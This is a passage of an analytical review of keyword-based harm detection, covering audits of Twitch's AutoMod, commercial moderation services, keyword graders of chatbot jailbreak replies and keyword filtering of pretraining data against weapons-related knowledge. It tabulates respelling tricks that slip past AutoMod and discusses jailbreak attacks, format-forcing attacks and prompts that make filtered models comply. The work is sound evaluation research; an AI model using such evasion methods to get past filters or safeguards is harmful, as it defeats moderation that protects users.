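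The SBIC result is more relevant to ordinary chat, because people wrote those posts for each other rather than for a test. Shukla and colleagues counted a post as hateful only if every annotator had found it offensive. A recall of 19% is poor for what should be the clearest cases, and recall fell further when they included posts that divided the annotators. The same rule makes precision look worse than it is, because posts that most but not all annotators found offensive counted as harmless. Some of the false alarms are therefore posts that many moderators would have wanted the filter to catch.

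About a quarter of the SBIC sample was hateful. If 3% of messages were hateful and the two error rates stayed the same, AutoMod's precision would fall from 42% to about 6%. The queue would then contain many harmless messages, although holding a message harms its writer less than deleting it if someone is watching the queue.

We also don't know what share of Twitch's hateful messages AutoMod catches, because none of the texts come from Twitch and two of the datasets concentrate on implicit hate. The researchers also reported results only for the discrimination filters. A screenshot in their paper shows AutoMod holding hostile messages about gay people under the label "Bullying", so a streamer who turned on the hostility filter as well would probably catch more.

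For comparison, they gave Twitch's community guidelines to seven openly available language models and had them judge 10,000 of the comments, half of them hateful. The models caught between 72% and 86% of the hateful comments, while AutoMod caught 24%. The models also raised more false alarms. Judging by its published F1, the model with the highest recall flagged about a third of the harmless comments, twice AutoMod's rate on the same test. Even so, the gap in recall is large enough to show that much of what AutoMod missed was recognisable from the text alone.

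### Which words AutoMod responded to

To find out why AutoMod missed so much, Shukla and colleagues took 110 hateful SBIC messages that it had let through and checked by hand that none contained a slur. One was a joke that all the slow black people are in jail. They then used a program to replace the name of the targeted group in each message with a slur for that group, and AutoMod caught all 110.

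A result of 110 out of 110 means the true rate for messages of this kind is very likely above 97%. The slurs almost certainly made the difference, because AutoMod's decisions are consistent. In a separate test, it blocked the same 35 of 100 hateful messages twice, although the second time they were mixed with 100 harmless ones. The researchers had chosen only messages that AutoMod missed, and an erratic detector would have caught some of those on a second attempt even without the slurs.

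It's less clear what this shows about AutoMod. Adding a slur makes a message more hateful, and Twitch's guidelines generally forbid hateful slurs regardless of intent, so a detector that understood every message perfectly but held only the worst ones would also have changed its verdict. AutoMod seems unlikely to work this way, since the annotators had unanimously voted the original messages offensive, but the experiment can't rule it out.

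Putting the words into harmless sentences is a better way to separate the two explanations. AutoMod should allow these sentences if it filters by severity and block them if it filters by the words themselves. The researchers picked 20 sensitive fragments from SBIC, none of them slurs, and had GPT-4o write sentences that used each one in an educational, empowering or neutral way, such as "We are a group of strong independent bitches and we get things done." AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the sentences at the "Some Filtering" setting and 98.5% at the maximum. Twitch's guidelines allow such uses when the intent is clear.

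These percentages are less precise than the number of sentences suggests. The prompt asked for ten sentences per fragment, or about 200 in total, but if AutoMod reacts to the fragment, sentences that share one will tend to get the same result. The effective sample size is then closer to 20, and 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 68% to 99%. Treating all the sentences as independent would put the margin of error on the 89.5% at only about four points. The researchers chose the fragments by hand, so the figure describes those fragments and not sensitive words in general. It also isn't the false-alarm rate for ordinary chat, since AutoMod flagged only 2% of the harmless statements in ToxiGen.

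The hateful messages in the two experiments contained slurs and the harmless ones contained milder words, so the same slur was never tested in both. A harmless sentence such as "He lost his job for calling her a [slur]" would have allowed that comparison.

Shukla and colleagues also had a language model look for swear words in AutoMod's errors. It found none in 89.8% of the misses, and it found some in about 73% of the false alarms on DynaHate. They take this as a sign that AutoMod relies on swearing, but they ran the check only on the errors. If 90% of all the hateful messages contain no swear word, then about 90% of the misses would contain none even if AutoMod ignored swearing. The same check on the messages that AutoMod got right would have shown whether it relies on swearing.

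The edited messages are good evidence that particular words drive AutoMod's verdicts, but poor evidence of how often that leads to mistakes in real chats. They also don't show that AutoMod is a word list. Twitch calls it machine learning, and the researchers could only observe which messages it held. A model trained on examples in which most of the hate contains slurs could learn to look for slurs. Röttger and colleagues warn in *HateCheck* that a model can do deceptively well on test data from its own collection by learning a simple rule like this. For a streamer, such a model may be worse than an actual word list, because it misses the same messages and has no list the streamer can read.

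### Messages removed before they reached AutoMod

Some of the messages never reached the viewer bot, and AutoMod sent no notice about them. Most of these contained specific slurs, so the researchers suspect that Twitch runs a site-wide blocklist that removes such messages before they reach AutoMod.

The paper doesn't state outright whether its recall figures count these messages as caught, but several of its results imply that they do. Recall on the Implicit Hate Corpus was still 0.18% with every AutoMod filter off, when, according to the paper, only the earlier removal was operating. The paper also attributes 37.4% of the recall on hate against black people to earlier removal, measured with the race filter off. The share was 6.1% for hate against Jews and 8.6% for hate against Muslims.

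Another result is harder to reconcile with this. When only the sexuality and gender filter was on, recall on the relevant SBIC posts was 32.0%, yet the paper gives 64.1% as the percentage removed early. If early removal counts as catching a message, recall can't be lower than the share removed early. The most natural reading is that the 64.1% is a share of the messages caught. In that case, AutoMod itself stopped only about 11% of these posts, and the presumed blocklist stopped about 21%.

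If that reading is right, the 22% overall recall is for Twitch's text filtering as a whole, and AutoMod's own recall is lower. The presumed blocklist may also have caught some of the 110 edited messages, because the slurs that the researchers inserted included the n-word, the most frequent word among the early removals. Those catches would not show what AutoMod responds to. The researchers could check this in their own logs, because they recorded which messages vanished.

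The harmless sentences are probably more reliable evidence about AutoMod. They contained no slurs, and the share blocked rose by nine percentage points when the researchers raised AutoMod's level. A separate blocklist would not explain that increase.

### Changed spellings

The researchers also tested whether users could get past AutoMod by disguising words. They picked 50 sensitive fragments from SBIC and had GPT-4o write one sentence with each fragment unchanged and six more with it altered.

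| Change | Example | Share moderated |
|---|---|---|
| None | `bitch` | 100% |
| Altered spelling that sounds the same | `bittch` | 42% |
| Added spaces | `bit ch` | 22% |
| Added punctuation | `b.it ch` | 20% |
| Several methods at once | `b.it ches` | 14% |
| Asterisks for letters | `b***ch` | 4% |
| Reversed letters | `sehctib` | 0% |

A respelt word keeps its meaning, so this experiment could have changed the spelling alone. However, the prompt asked for a different sentence each time, so the rest of the message changed too. AutoMod moderated all 50 sentences with the ordinary spelling, which suggests that the surrounding words made little difference, but reusing the same sentence would have removed the doubt.

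A more serious problem is that the prompt asked for meaningful sentences, not hateful ones. The paper calls the results recall, but they measure how often AutoMod reacts to a fragment, whether or not the message is harmful. This tests the first of the four claims, that a detector matches its patterns. Some of the disguises also matter less than others. Few viewers would read "sehctib" as an insult at chat speed, and people who type asterisks are often censoring themselves out of politeness.

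Still, the drop from 100% to about 20% after adding a space or a full stop is consistent with a filter that looks up words, and hard to reconcile with the 2016 report that AutoMod could spot such tricks. In *HateCheck*, Perspective caught 68% to 89% of hateful cases with altered spelling, while SiftNinja caught at most 23%. Those cases often disguise an ordinary word like "hate" and leave the name of the group intact, so the comparison with AutoMod is only rough.

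This weakness is the easiest in the audit to repair. AutoMod recognised every disguise except reversal for some common terms, including the n-word. A moderator could write patterns for other terms, as Discord recommends, but no such pattern will catch the joke about slow runners.

### Five commercial moderation services

Twitch is a single platform, and its AutoMod filter could be unusually crude. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five services that companies can use to moderate their own sites: OpenAI's moderation service, Perspective, and products from Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon. The audit sent them over five million queries based on four datasets.

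All five services missed a lot of implicit hate, particularly against LGBTQIA+ people. One example from ToxiGen links a person's worth to the melanin in their skin, without naming a group or using a slur. The services also flagged too many harmless texts, including replies arguing against hate, reclaimed slurs, and content about black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest.

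Shukla and colleagues describe their findings as almost identical to those of Hartmann and colleagues. The errors follow a similar pattern, but different words seem to cause them. Hartmann and colleagues found that the services often rely on the names of groups, such as "black". AutoMod can't be reacting to such names in general, because it let through 110 hateful messages that used the targeted group's ordinary name and passed 98% of ToxiGen's harmless statements, which are about minority groups. It did block some sentences because of a group's name, including one that said all LGBTQ people should live freely.

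The difference affects how to fix these systems. A service that wrongly flags messages because they contain "black" will silence black people who talk about their own lives, and its builders might fix that by training it on more harmless messages that mention black people. A filter that flags only messages with slurs will let most of those harmless messages through, but it will also miss insults that don't contain a slur.

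The two audits used similar datasets and methods, so they support each other less than two unrelated studies would. Still, their agreement makes it unlikely that the failure to catch implicit hate is unique to Twitch.

### Trigger words in benchmarks

If the harmful items in a benchmark contain obvious trigger words and the harmless items don't, a word list will get a high score without detecting harm. The combined list caught 89% of the hateful tweets in Rahman and colleagues' data, but it would catch only 30% on a forum where 30% of the hateful messages contain a listed word.

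For a trained model that leans on trigger words without depending on them entirely, the calculation has two parts:

recall = (share with a trigger word × recall on those) + (share without × recall on those).

Suppose a model catches 98% of hateful messages that contain a slur and 5% of those that don't. Its recall is about 89% on a benchmark where 90% of the hateful messages contain slurs, but about 33% on a forum where only 30% do. The model misses 95% of hateful messages without slurs in both places, but the benchmark has too few of them to lower its recall much.

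The false-alarm rate can mislead in the same way. If the harmless items are all recipes and weather reports, the model will rarely flag one, and its builders won't learn whether it flags a reclaimed slur or a question about killing a Python process.

*HateCheck* and XSTest address this problem for hate speech and for chatbots' refusals, but many datasets still have it. *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports that AI safety datasets overuse words that signal harm. A word list or refusal filter that passes on such a dataset may be detecting those words rather than harm.

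A benchmark can also make a detector look worse than it would be in use. The hateful items in ToxiGen and the Implicit Hate Corpus are mostly implicit, so any detector that relies on slurs will do badly on them. If most of the hate in a chat contains slurs, a recall of 6% or 7% greatly understates how well the detector would work there.

An evaluator can address both problems by reporting recall separately for harmful items with and without a listed word, and the false-alarm rate separately for harmless items with and without one. A moderator can then read a sample of messages from their own chat, estimate how common each kind is, and work out the recall to expect. The separate results are known in advance for a pure word list, which flags every item containing a listed word and no others. They would be more informative than the overall 22% for a system like AutoMod, whose rules nobody outside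 Twitch can read.

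## Keyword graders of chatbot replies compared with human readers

Researchers who test chatbots for jailbreaks often apply word lists to the replies, whereas AutoMod checks what people type. Refusal-phrase matching counts every reply without a listed phrase as harmful. Papers report and compare the share of such replies, called the attack success rate.

A harmless reply without a listed phrase, such as a roundabout refusal or an answer too vague to help anyone, is a false alarm and raises the reported rate. A harmful reply that happens to contain a listed phrase is a miss and lowers it. Together they give

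observed rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate.

False alarms raise the measured rate of harmful replies and misses lower it, so a grader can misclassify many individual replies and still produce roughly the right rate. But when most replies are harmless, there are far more chances for false alarms than for misses.

### Checks against human labels

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, tested two graders, a list of refusal phrases and GPT-4, before choosing one for their experiments. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a successful jailbreak. Three experts labelled 100 replies, and the majority decided each label.

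| | Keyword grader | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the experts | 62% | 92% |
| False-alarm rate | 53.2% | 4.8% |
| Harmful replies missed | 13.2% | 13.2% |

These percentages fit a set of 38 harmful and 62 harmless replies. If so, the keyword grader would have flagged 33 of the harmful replies and 33 of the harmless ones, giving a harm rate of 66%, compared with the experts' 38%. GPT-4 would have flagged 33 harmful replies and 3 harmless ones, for a rate of 36%. Both graders would have missed five harmful replies, so they differed only in false alarms.

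The phrase list could explain both kinds of error. It includes "I cannot" but not "I can't" or "I won't", so the reply "I can't help with that" would be counted as a successful jailbreak. It also includes "As an", so a harmful answer beginning "As an experienced chemist" would be counted as a refusal. Park and colleagues don't say which replies caused the errors, so it's unclear how much adding a few phrases would have helped.

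Phrase matching did much better in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, where it reached 90% agreement with human readers. However, that test used different phrases and chatbots, and included only replies on which the readers agreed with each other.

*The Cost of Thinking* (Yang, 2026) used a larger set of 1,440 labelled items to choose a grader for a study of models that can reason in writing before answering. Keyword matching had a precision of about 60%, the lowest of the methods compared. Three language models used individually as graders varied widely in precision, with a standard deviation of 8.71 points. Counting a reply as harmful only if all three models labelled it harmful brought precision close to 100%, though requiring a unanimous vote can only lower recall compared with requiring two out of three.

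Yang attributes the low keyword precision to the model's written reasoning, which often covers whether a request is legal or ethical and so contains words on the list. But if a refusal phrase marks a reply as safe, extra phrases in the reasoning make the grader miss harmful replies, which lowers recall. Low precision has to come from harmless replies that contain no listed phrase. The 60% is still informative, but it probably has a different explanation.

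The most recent comparison, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, September 2026), tested six graders on two sets of human-labelled replies but included no keyword graders. Five of the six use a language model to judge replies, and the other is a classifier trained for the purpose. The best was JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and checks how well the reply answers each. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of the 400 replies in one set and 95.2% of the 330 in the other, with false-alarm rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. The JADES team also made the set of 400, but JADES did just as well against its rivals on the other set, which came from the team behind a competing grader.

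Mu didn't test refusal-phrase matching on the set of 330 replies, but the set's makeup suggests it would perform poorly. The set's builders had removed all explicit refusals, and the human labels counted only 73 of the remaining replies as successful jailbreaks. The other 257 neither refused nor gave real help. A refusal-phrase grader would presumably flag nearly all 330 as jailbreaks, for a precision of about 22%. A longer phrase list wouldn't fix that, because the replies contain no explicit refusals to match.

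In the same data, false alarms and misses can partly cancel out in the overall success rate. The grader from JailbreakBench, a public set of jailbreak tests, had a precision of only 64.7% on the 330 replies. Its published scores imply about 30 false alarms and 18 misses, yet it would have reported a success rate of 26%, close to the 22% from human labels. That may be accurate enough for someone who only wants the overall rate, but someone using the grader to collect harmful replies would find that about a third of them were not harmful.

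### Correcting a reported rate

If we know a grader's error rates, we can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate).

If a paper reports a rate of 60% and its keyword grader has the error rates that Park and colleagues measured, the true rate is (0.60 − 0.532) / (0.868 − 0.532), or about 20%.

The corrected rate is very sensitive to the estimated false-alarm rate. About two fewer false alarms among the 62 harmless replies would lower the false-alarm rate to 50% and give a corrected rate of 27%, while about two more would raise it to 56% and give 13%. The 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 41% to 65%. At 41% the corrected rate is just over 40%, and at 65% the formula gives a negative number. A sample of 100 labelled replies is therefore too small to correct this grader's results,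 though it is large enough to show that the grader is bad.

The formula also gives the number of labels needed. When the true rate is about 20%, an error of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate moves the corrected rate by about 2.4 points. To get the corrected rate to within five points, researchers would need to label about 2,100 harmless replies, even if they knew the recall exactly. They could get the same margin without the keyword grader by labelling a random sample of 250 of the replies being studied. A grader with GPT-4's error rates would require only about 70 labelled harmless replies, so the correction is most practical for graders that are already accurate enough to need little correction.

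The error rates can change completely from one chatbot to the next, so labelling 2,100 replies to measure them may not be worthwhile if they won't apply to later experiments. Park and colleagues used their keyword grader on two more datasets, and on both it gave a success rate of 0% for Llama 2 7B. With a false-alarm rate of 53%, it should have flagged about half of the replies even if every one was harmless. Llama 2 presumably refused in stock phrases on the grader's list. Putting 0% into the formula with the original error rates gives a true rate of minus 158%.

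### The Failure-First reports

A much larger comparison comes from Failure-First, a project that tests how language models, especially those that control robots, respond to attacks. In March 2026 it published an analysis on its own website of 4,875 results graded by both a keyword grader and a language model. The keyword grader labelled 3,851 of them "compliance". The language model graders judged 1,258 of these at least partly harmful and did not confirm the other 67.3%. Cohen's kappa between the two methods was 0.269.

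This keyword grader does more than look for refusals. It also treats step-by-step formatting and words related to the attack as signs of compliance, so its errors needn't resemble those of a plain phrase list. The model graders sorted its "compliance" verdicts like this:

| Model graders' verdict | Number of results |
|---|---|
| Fully or partly harmful | 1,258 |
| Refusal | 700 |
| Harmful content wrapped in a refusal | 354 |
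| Reply to an ordinary question, not an attack | 953 |
| Ungradeable, or an error in grading | 585 |

The 953 replies to ordinary questions shouldn't count against the keyword grader as it is usually used. Refusal-phrase matching relies on the assumption that every request is harmful, which is true of most jailbreak tests. An ungradeable result doesn't show that the grader was wrong, either. Excluding these two groups leaves 2,312 results and lowers the unconfirmed share to about 46%.

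Failure-First counts the 354 results in the third row as errors by the keyword grader, even though it defines them as harmful content in the language of a refusal. The grader seems right to flag harmful content even when the reply opens with an apology. If these results count as harmful, only the 700 refusals are errors, and the unconfirmed share is about 30%.

The low kappa has a similar cause. It is calculated over four categories, but the keyword grader can produce only two of them, so it disagrees with the human readers whenever they choose either of the others. Merging the categories into harmful and harmless gives a kappa of 0.35, which rises to 0.50 if harmful content wrapped in a refusal counts as harmful. That is still unimpressive, but it suggests that the grader is somewhat useful, though crude.

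All these figures depend on the model graders' verdicts being correct, but some of the models graded poorly. When Failure-First audited 20 verdicts from Qwen3 1.7B, a very small model, only 3 were right. The model tended to label refusals, ordinary answers and gibberish as "partial" compliance. Since partial compliance counts as confirmation, these mistakes probably made the keyword grader look better than it was.

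Failure-First reports a separate analysis that used only Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger model from Anthropic. It left 79.9% of 1,840 "compliance" verdicts unconfirmed. Failure-First's breakdown shows that more than half of the 1,840 were ordinary questions or ungradeable. Leaving those out and counting wrapped harmful content as harmful gives an unconfirmed share of 30%, the same as in the first analysis. The two analyses share data, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first, but it does suggest that the weak graders aren't responsible for the 30%.

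The sample is a bigger limitation. It consists of the 4,875 results that had both kinds of grade, and Failure-First acknowledges that it isn't random. It also excludes models modified to stop them refusing. In another analysis, Failure-First reports a kappa of 0.834 with such models included, against 0.126 on a set without them. The modified models comply with most requests, so both graders usually give the same verdict. The kappa for this keyword grader therefore depends heavily on whether the sample includes modified models.

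Failure-First's *Grader Comparison Report* mentions a human-verified set of 300 replies with 82% agreement, but doesn't make clear whether that figure is the agreement between the two graders or between one of them and people. The project's main comparison contains no human labels.

### Multiplying by the confirmation rate

Failure-First suggests correcting success rates reported by others by multiplying them by its own confirmation rate of 32.7%, so a reported 60% becomes 19.6%. The project calls this a rough estimate that depends on the grader, the models and the attacks, but it also advises regulators to divide keyword-based rates by about two or three.

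The result is close to the correction formula's 20% only by coincidence. The confirmation rate is the grader's precision, which depends on how many of the replies are harmful. Multiplying by it also leaves out the harmful replies that the grader missed. The table shows the results for three imaginary chatbots if the keyword grader has the error rates from the set of 100 replies.

| True rate | Keyword grader reports | Reported rate × 32.7% |
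|---|---|---|
| 5% | 55% | 18% |
| 40% | 67% | 22% |
| 80% | 80% | 26% |

The multiplication makes a fairly safe chatbot look more than three times as vulnerable as it is, and makes a chatbot that complies with most harmful requests look reasonably safe. In the last row, the reported rate was already correct before the multiplication.

The project's own results show how much the right multiplier varies. In its main analysis, the unconfirmed share ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the model. One model at 0% had only 21 results, but an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had 106, and its share was 98.1%. On an older set of 1,154 results, regrading lowered the success rate from 36.2% to 15.9%, which Failure-First describes as a 2.3-fold overcount. Keyword graders can also undercount. In one set of tests on Anthropic's Claude, according to Failure-First, the success rate was 4%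 with the keyword grader and 30.4% with a model grader, because the harmful answers came in a structured format that the keyword grader didn't detect. Multiplying the 4% by the confirmation rate would have lowered it to about 1%.

### Conclusions that Failure-First withdrew

In late March 2026, Failure-First tested whether a safety instruction given to a chatbot before the conversation starts protects it against attacks. The project ran ten attacks on three free models under four conditions, for 120 replies in all. It graded the replies by keyword and later had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade them again.

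| Instruction to the chatbot | Success rate, keyword grader | Success rate, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 33% |
| One line against harmful content | 40% | 7% |
| Five safety rules | 40% | 3% |
| A list of common attacks to watch for | 30% | 7% |

After the regrade, Failure-First published a correction that withdrew three claims from the original write-up. The original numbers remain available next to the new ones. The evidence is stronger against some of these claims than others.

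One withdrawn claim was that attacks demanding a reply in a fixed format, such as JSON, succeed whatever the instruction. The keyword grader had counted all 12 replies to this attack as harmful. Haiku counted all three replies given without an instruction as harmful, but only one of the other nine. Some chatbots had produced valid JSON in which the requested action was "refuse", so the keyword grader was clearly wrong about those replies, even though the sample was small. It apparently treated the format as a sign of compliance.

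The project had also claimed that warning a chatbot about common attacks could make it more vulnerable to emotional manipulation. This claim was based on a single reply, which Haiku classified as harmless. With only three replies per condition, the evidence would have been too weak to publish even if the keyword grader had been right.

The third claim was that simple instructions have no effect on permissive models. The model was Nvidia's Nemotron 30B, which had a keyword success rate of 80% whether it was given no instruction, the one-line instruction or the five rules. The correction calls the claim false and says the regrade revealed an effect. But when Haiku regraded the replies, the success rates were 10% with no instruction, 10% with one line, 0% with five rules and 20% with the list of attacks. Each rate is based on ten replies, so none differs from the no-instruction rate by more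 than one reply. The regrade shows that the model wasn't permissive to begin with, but it doesn't show whether the instructions had any effect.

Most of the overall improvement came from a different model, Nemotron Nano 9B. Seven of its ten replies were harmful with no instruction, compared with zero or one with each of the three instructions.

Failure-First argues that keyword graders are biased against finding that defences work. Its explanation is that a chatbot with a safety instruction discusses the request at length before declining, and the keyword grader mistakes the discussion for compliance. This may well happen, but a grader whose error rates never changed would hide the effect too. If two conditions share the same error rates, then

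observed difference = true difference × (recall − false-alarm rate).

In the set of 100 replies, the keyword grader had a recall of 72% and a false-alarm rate of 39%. At those rates, a true drop of 30 percentage points appears as a drop of about 10. If the same rates held in every condition of this experiment, Haiku's figures would imply keyword rates of about 50%, 41%, 40% and 41%. The actual keyword rates were 50%, 40%, 40% and 30%. Longer refusals are therefore not needed to explain the data. Only the fourth condition fits poorly, because the keyword grader flagged fewer replies there than constant error rates predict.

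### When a keyword grader is good enough

Helm and colleagues give practical reasons for using a keyword grader. They needed to grade about 215,000 replies from 82 models, and they describe their phrase list as "deterministic, free, and instantaneous". They also had GPT-4o-mini grade a sample of 38,947 replies and reported their main results under both graders.

The average success rate was 51.3% by keyword and 22.6% by GPT-4o-mini. The average absolute gap was almost the same as the difference between these averages, so the keyword rate was higher for nearly every model. But the two graders ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.87. A keyword grader may therefore be good enough for choosing which of 80 models to test more carefully, even though it badly overstates how vulnerable they are. This is uncertain because the comparison has no human labels, and both graders could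 be making some of the same mistakes.

Keyword graders can also overstate how well a defence works, as their experiment with defences shows. They put an example of a chatbot refusing a harmful request before each new request. With their best method of choosing the example, the attack success rate across 30 models fell by 32.7 points according to the keyword grader but only 22.1 points according to GPT-4o-mini. One likely reason is that a chatbot copies the wording of the refusal it has just seen. Replies that would have been vague or off-topic then become refusals containing a listed phrase, which the keyword grader counts as an improvement even though the earlier replies were also harmless. Whether keyword grading overstates or understates a defence's effect depends on how the defence changes the wording of refusals, and a researcher has to read some replies to find out.

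Keyword grading is riskier when the differences being compared are small. Helm and colleagues also asked whether it is better to borrow a defence from a model that behaves similarly or from one by the same company. Borrowing from the similarly behaving model worked better under both graders, by 4.1 points with keywords and 0.9 with GPT-4o-mini. The keyword grader alone would have given the right direction but made the advantage look more than four times as large.

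Cost is a weaker argument for keyword graders than it used to be. Helm and colleagues graded only a sample of the original replies with GPT-4o-mini because of the expense, but later used it to grade about 426,000 replies from the defence experiments. They estimated that the 1.5 million model calls in the main experiment cost around $1,000. A group that can pay to generate hundreds of thousands of replies can probably also afford a cheap model to grade them.

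The phrase list can also be used only to set aside obvious refusals. Yang describes 2023 work by Liu and colleagues that did this and had a GPT model recheck the rest. A keyword "refusal" is usually more trustworthy than a keyword "compliance". In the 4,875 results that Failure-First analysed, the model graders judged only 6.7% of the keyword refusals harmful. However, most replies can still need rechecking. In the set of 100 labelled by experts, the list would have set aside only 34 replies, and 5 of those were harmful. Those five would not be rechecked, so someone still has to read a sample of the discarded replies.

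## Keyword filtering of training data judged by what the model learns

Developers filter training data so that the model will know less about some subject. To check whether it does, researchers can train one model on all the data and an otherwise identical model on the filtered data, then give both the same test. This method doesn't require anyone to label hundreds of millions of web pages. In principle, the test results also reflect the filter's misses, because the second model will have learned from any dangerous page that the filter let through.

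But an exam score also depends on other things, such as how easy the questions are to guess. In the two main studies of this kind, the exam also shares source material with the detectors or with their test data.

### A word list from the exam's own papers

Both studies use WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public set of multiple-choice questions that Li and colleagues released in 2024. *ICCU* (2026) counts 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The questions are meant to be closely related to dangerous knowledge without revealing it. One question in the biology part, WMDP-Bio, asks which viral vector carries genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells.

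WMDP-Bio comes with 24,453 scientific papers, including the ones its creators used to write the questions. O'Brien and colleagues drew their biology word list from this collection, which includes the 15,231 papers mentioned earlier. They had the language model Llama 3.3 70B extract terms from those papers, then asked it whether each term, by itself, was relevant to biological risk. This check was fairly lenient, since "vertebrate cells" and "microcephaly" are both on the final list.

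They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages, then another 50 billion in a final phase with more scientific papers and more example questions and answers. The keyword list, which requires two matching terms, flagged 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the documents in the final phase.

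For some models, O'Brien and colleagues removed everything the keyword list flagged. For others, their small classifier reviewed the flagged documents first. In the final phase, it cleared nearly half of them, so the filter removed only 4.96% of all documents. The classifier would have cleared far more at an ordinary cut-off, but the researchers preferred removing too much to missing something, so they rejected any flagged document with a passage that scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1.

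### What the filtered models knew

It is easy to beat chance on WMDP-Bio without knowing the subject. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% right, while random guessing gets 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two stricter versions. The first drops 405 questions that three larger models all answered correctly from the options alone, and keeps the other 868. The second has 1,076 questions and never shows the model the options together. Instead, the researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, and count the most probable one as its choice.

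The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five models. MMLU is an exam in 57 school and professional subjects. The last column is the average of MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

| Filter for web pages | Filter for final phase | WMDP-Bio, options shown | WMDP-Bio, options hidden | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
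| List | List | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| List | List and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |
| List and classifier | List | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 56.2 |

With the options hidden, all four filtered models did about as well as random guessing. With the options shown, they scored six to nine points below the unfiltered model but stayed well above the 25% expected from chance. Some of that remaining accuracy probably comes from inferring the answer from the options. Llama 3.3 70B got 54.67% of the full exam right from the options alone. Even among the 868 questions left after removing those that all three models had guessed, that works out to about a third correct. A filtered model that scores 35% on these questions may therefore have learned very little about the subject.

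Another possibility is that the filter removed practice questions along with the biology and left the models less used to multiple-choice exams. To check, O'Brien and colleagues further trained the unfiltered model and one filtered model on 98,764 documents of multiple-choice questions, which they had screened with the word list. Both models gained about two points, so the gap of nearly ten points remained.

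These are good results for a word list. The list alone lowered the scores about as much as the list and classifier together. A score on 868 questions has a margin of error of about three points either way, so we can't rank the four filters from the table.

The classifier returned some of the harmless documents to the training data. This may have helped on MMLU, where the list-only model lost 1.7 points and the model with a classifier in the final phase lost almost nothing. But the model with a classifier in both phases lost a full point, although it should have kept more harmless text. Part of the difference in scores is therefore probably chance variation between training runs.

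The 57.9 in the last column means even less, because nearly all of the gain over the unfiltered model comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The unfiltered model scored 47.1% on LAMBADA in this comparison but 51.9% elsewhere in the paper.

O'Brien and colleagues didn't measure their filters' accuracy on the actual training data. They argue that recall must have been high enough because the filtered models scored so close to chance. That seems right for the knowledge that WMDP-Bio tests, in a model of this size and training, but it might not hold for a more capable model. Their unfiltered model scored 52.8% on the full exam, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is only slightly larger but was trained on far more data, scored 72.4%. A model that learns more from its data may also learn more from the pages a keyword list misses.

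Some evidence goes against this worry. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used trained classifiers to remove medical text from training data and found that filtering became more effective as models grew. Removing whole documents left the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, only as good on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computation.

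O'Brien and colleagues also released a model filtered with the classifier's cut-off set at 0.5, which removed only 0.94% of the web documents, about a ninth of what the list flagged. They left this model out of their main tests, though the comparison would have been particularly useful. If the model had learned as little of the targeted material as the other filtered models, the list would be useful mainly as a low-compute way of choosing documents for the classifier to read.

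### What filtering did not prevent

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of WMDP papers. The filtered models scored close to chance on the questions alone, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the abstract. The researchers point out that a user who can search for such text could also read it without the model's help. Still, a model may help a novice understand the text.

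Circuit breaking, a form of extra training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, did better here, making the models much worse at using the abstracts. But *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports that filtering takes more retraining to undo than knowledge removal after training does, though O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that even the amounts of retraining they tested are small in absolute terms.

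Filtering's success with biology doesn't carry over to every kind of harm. O'Brien and colleagues also tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from Maini and colleagues, one trained on ordinary data and the other on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was considerably easier to trick with prompts that began with examples of harmful requests and compliant answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can keep a model from learning precise knowledge, which it can get only from a small share of its training documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply.

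This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments also used different filters, models and measures of success, any of which might account for the difference. Either way, the biology result is not evidence that filtering with a list of obscene words would make a model behave better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a similarly limited claim, that filtering is effective against "some undesired capabilities".

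### Six detectors at Anthropic

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, ran a similar experiment at the AI company Anthropic, on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six ways of detecting dangerous documents:

- a small language model trained on labelled examples;
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, with written instructions on what to flag;
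- a comparison of how predictable a document is to an ordinary model and to one given extra training on dangerous documents;
- the same comparison, with the dangerous documents in the second model's prompt instead;
- FastText, a very cheap classifier that learns from single words and pairs of words;
- string matching, which measures the density of names from a list of dangerous entities.

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to test the detectors on, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. A version of the model without the usual safety training wrote the harmful documents by answering WMDP questions, and the model wrote the harmless ones by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the best detector on this test, with an F1 of 0.96, and the small trained model came second with 0.94. The team left string matching out of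 the comparison because they had designed the name list to catch only part of the harm.

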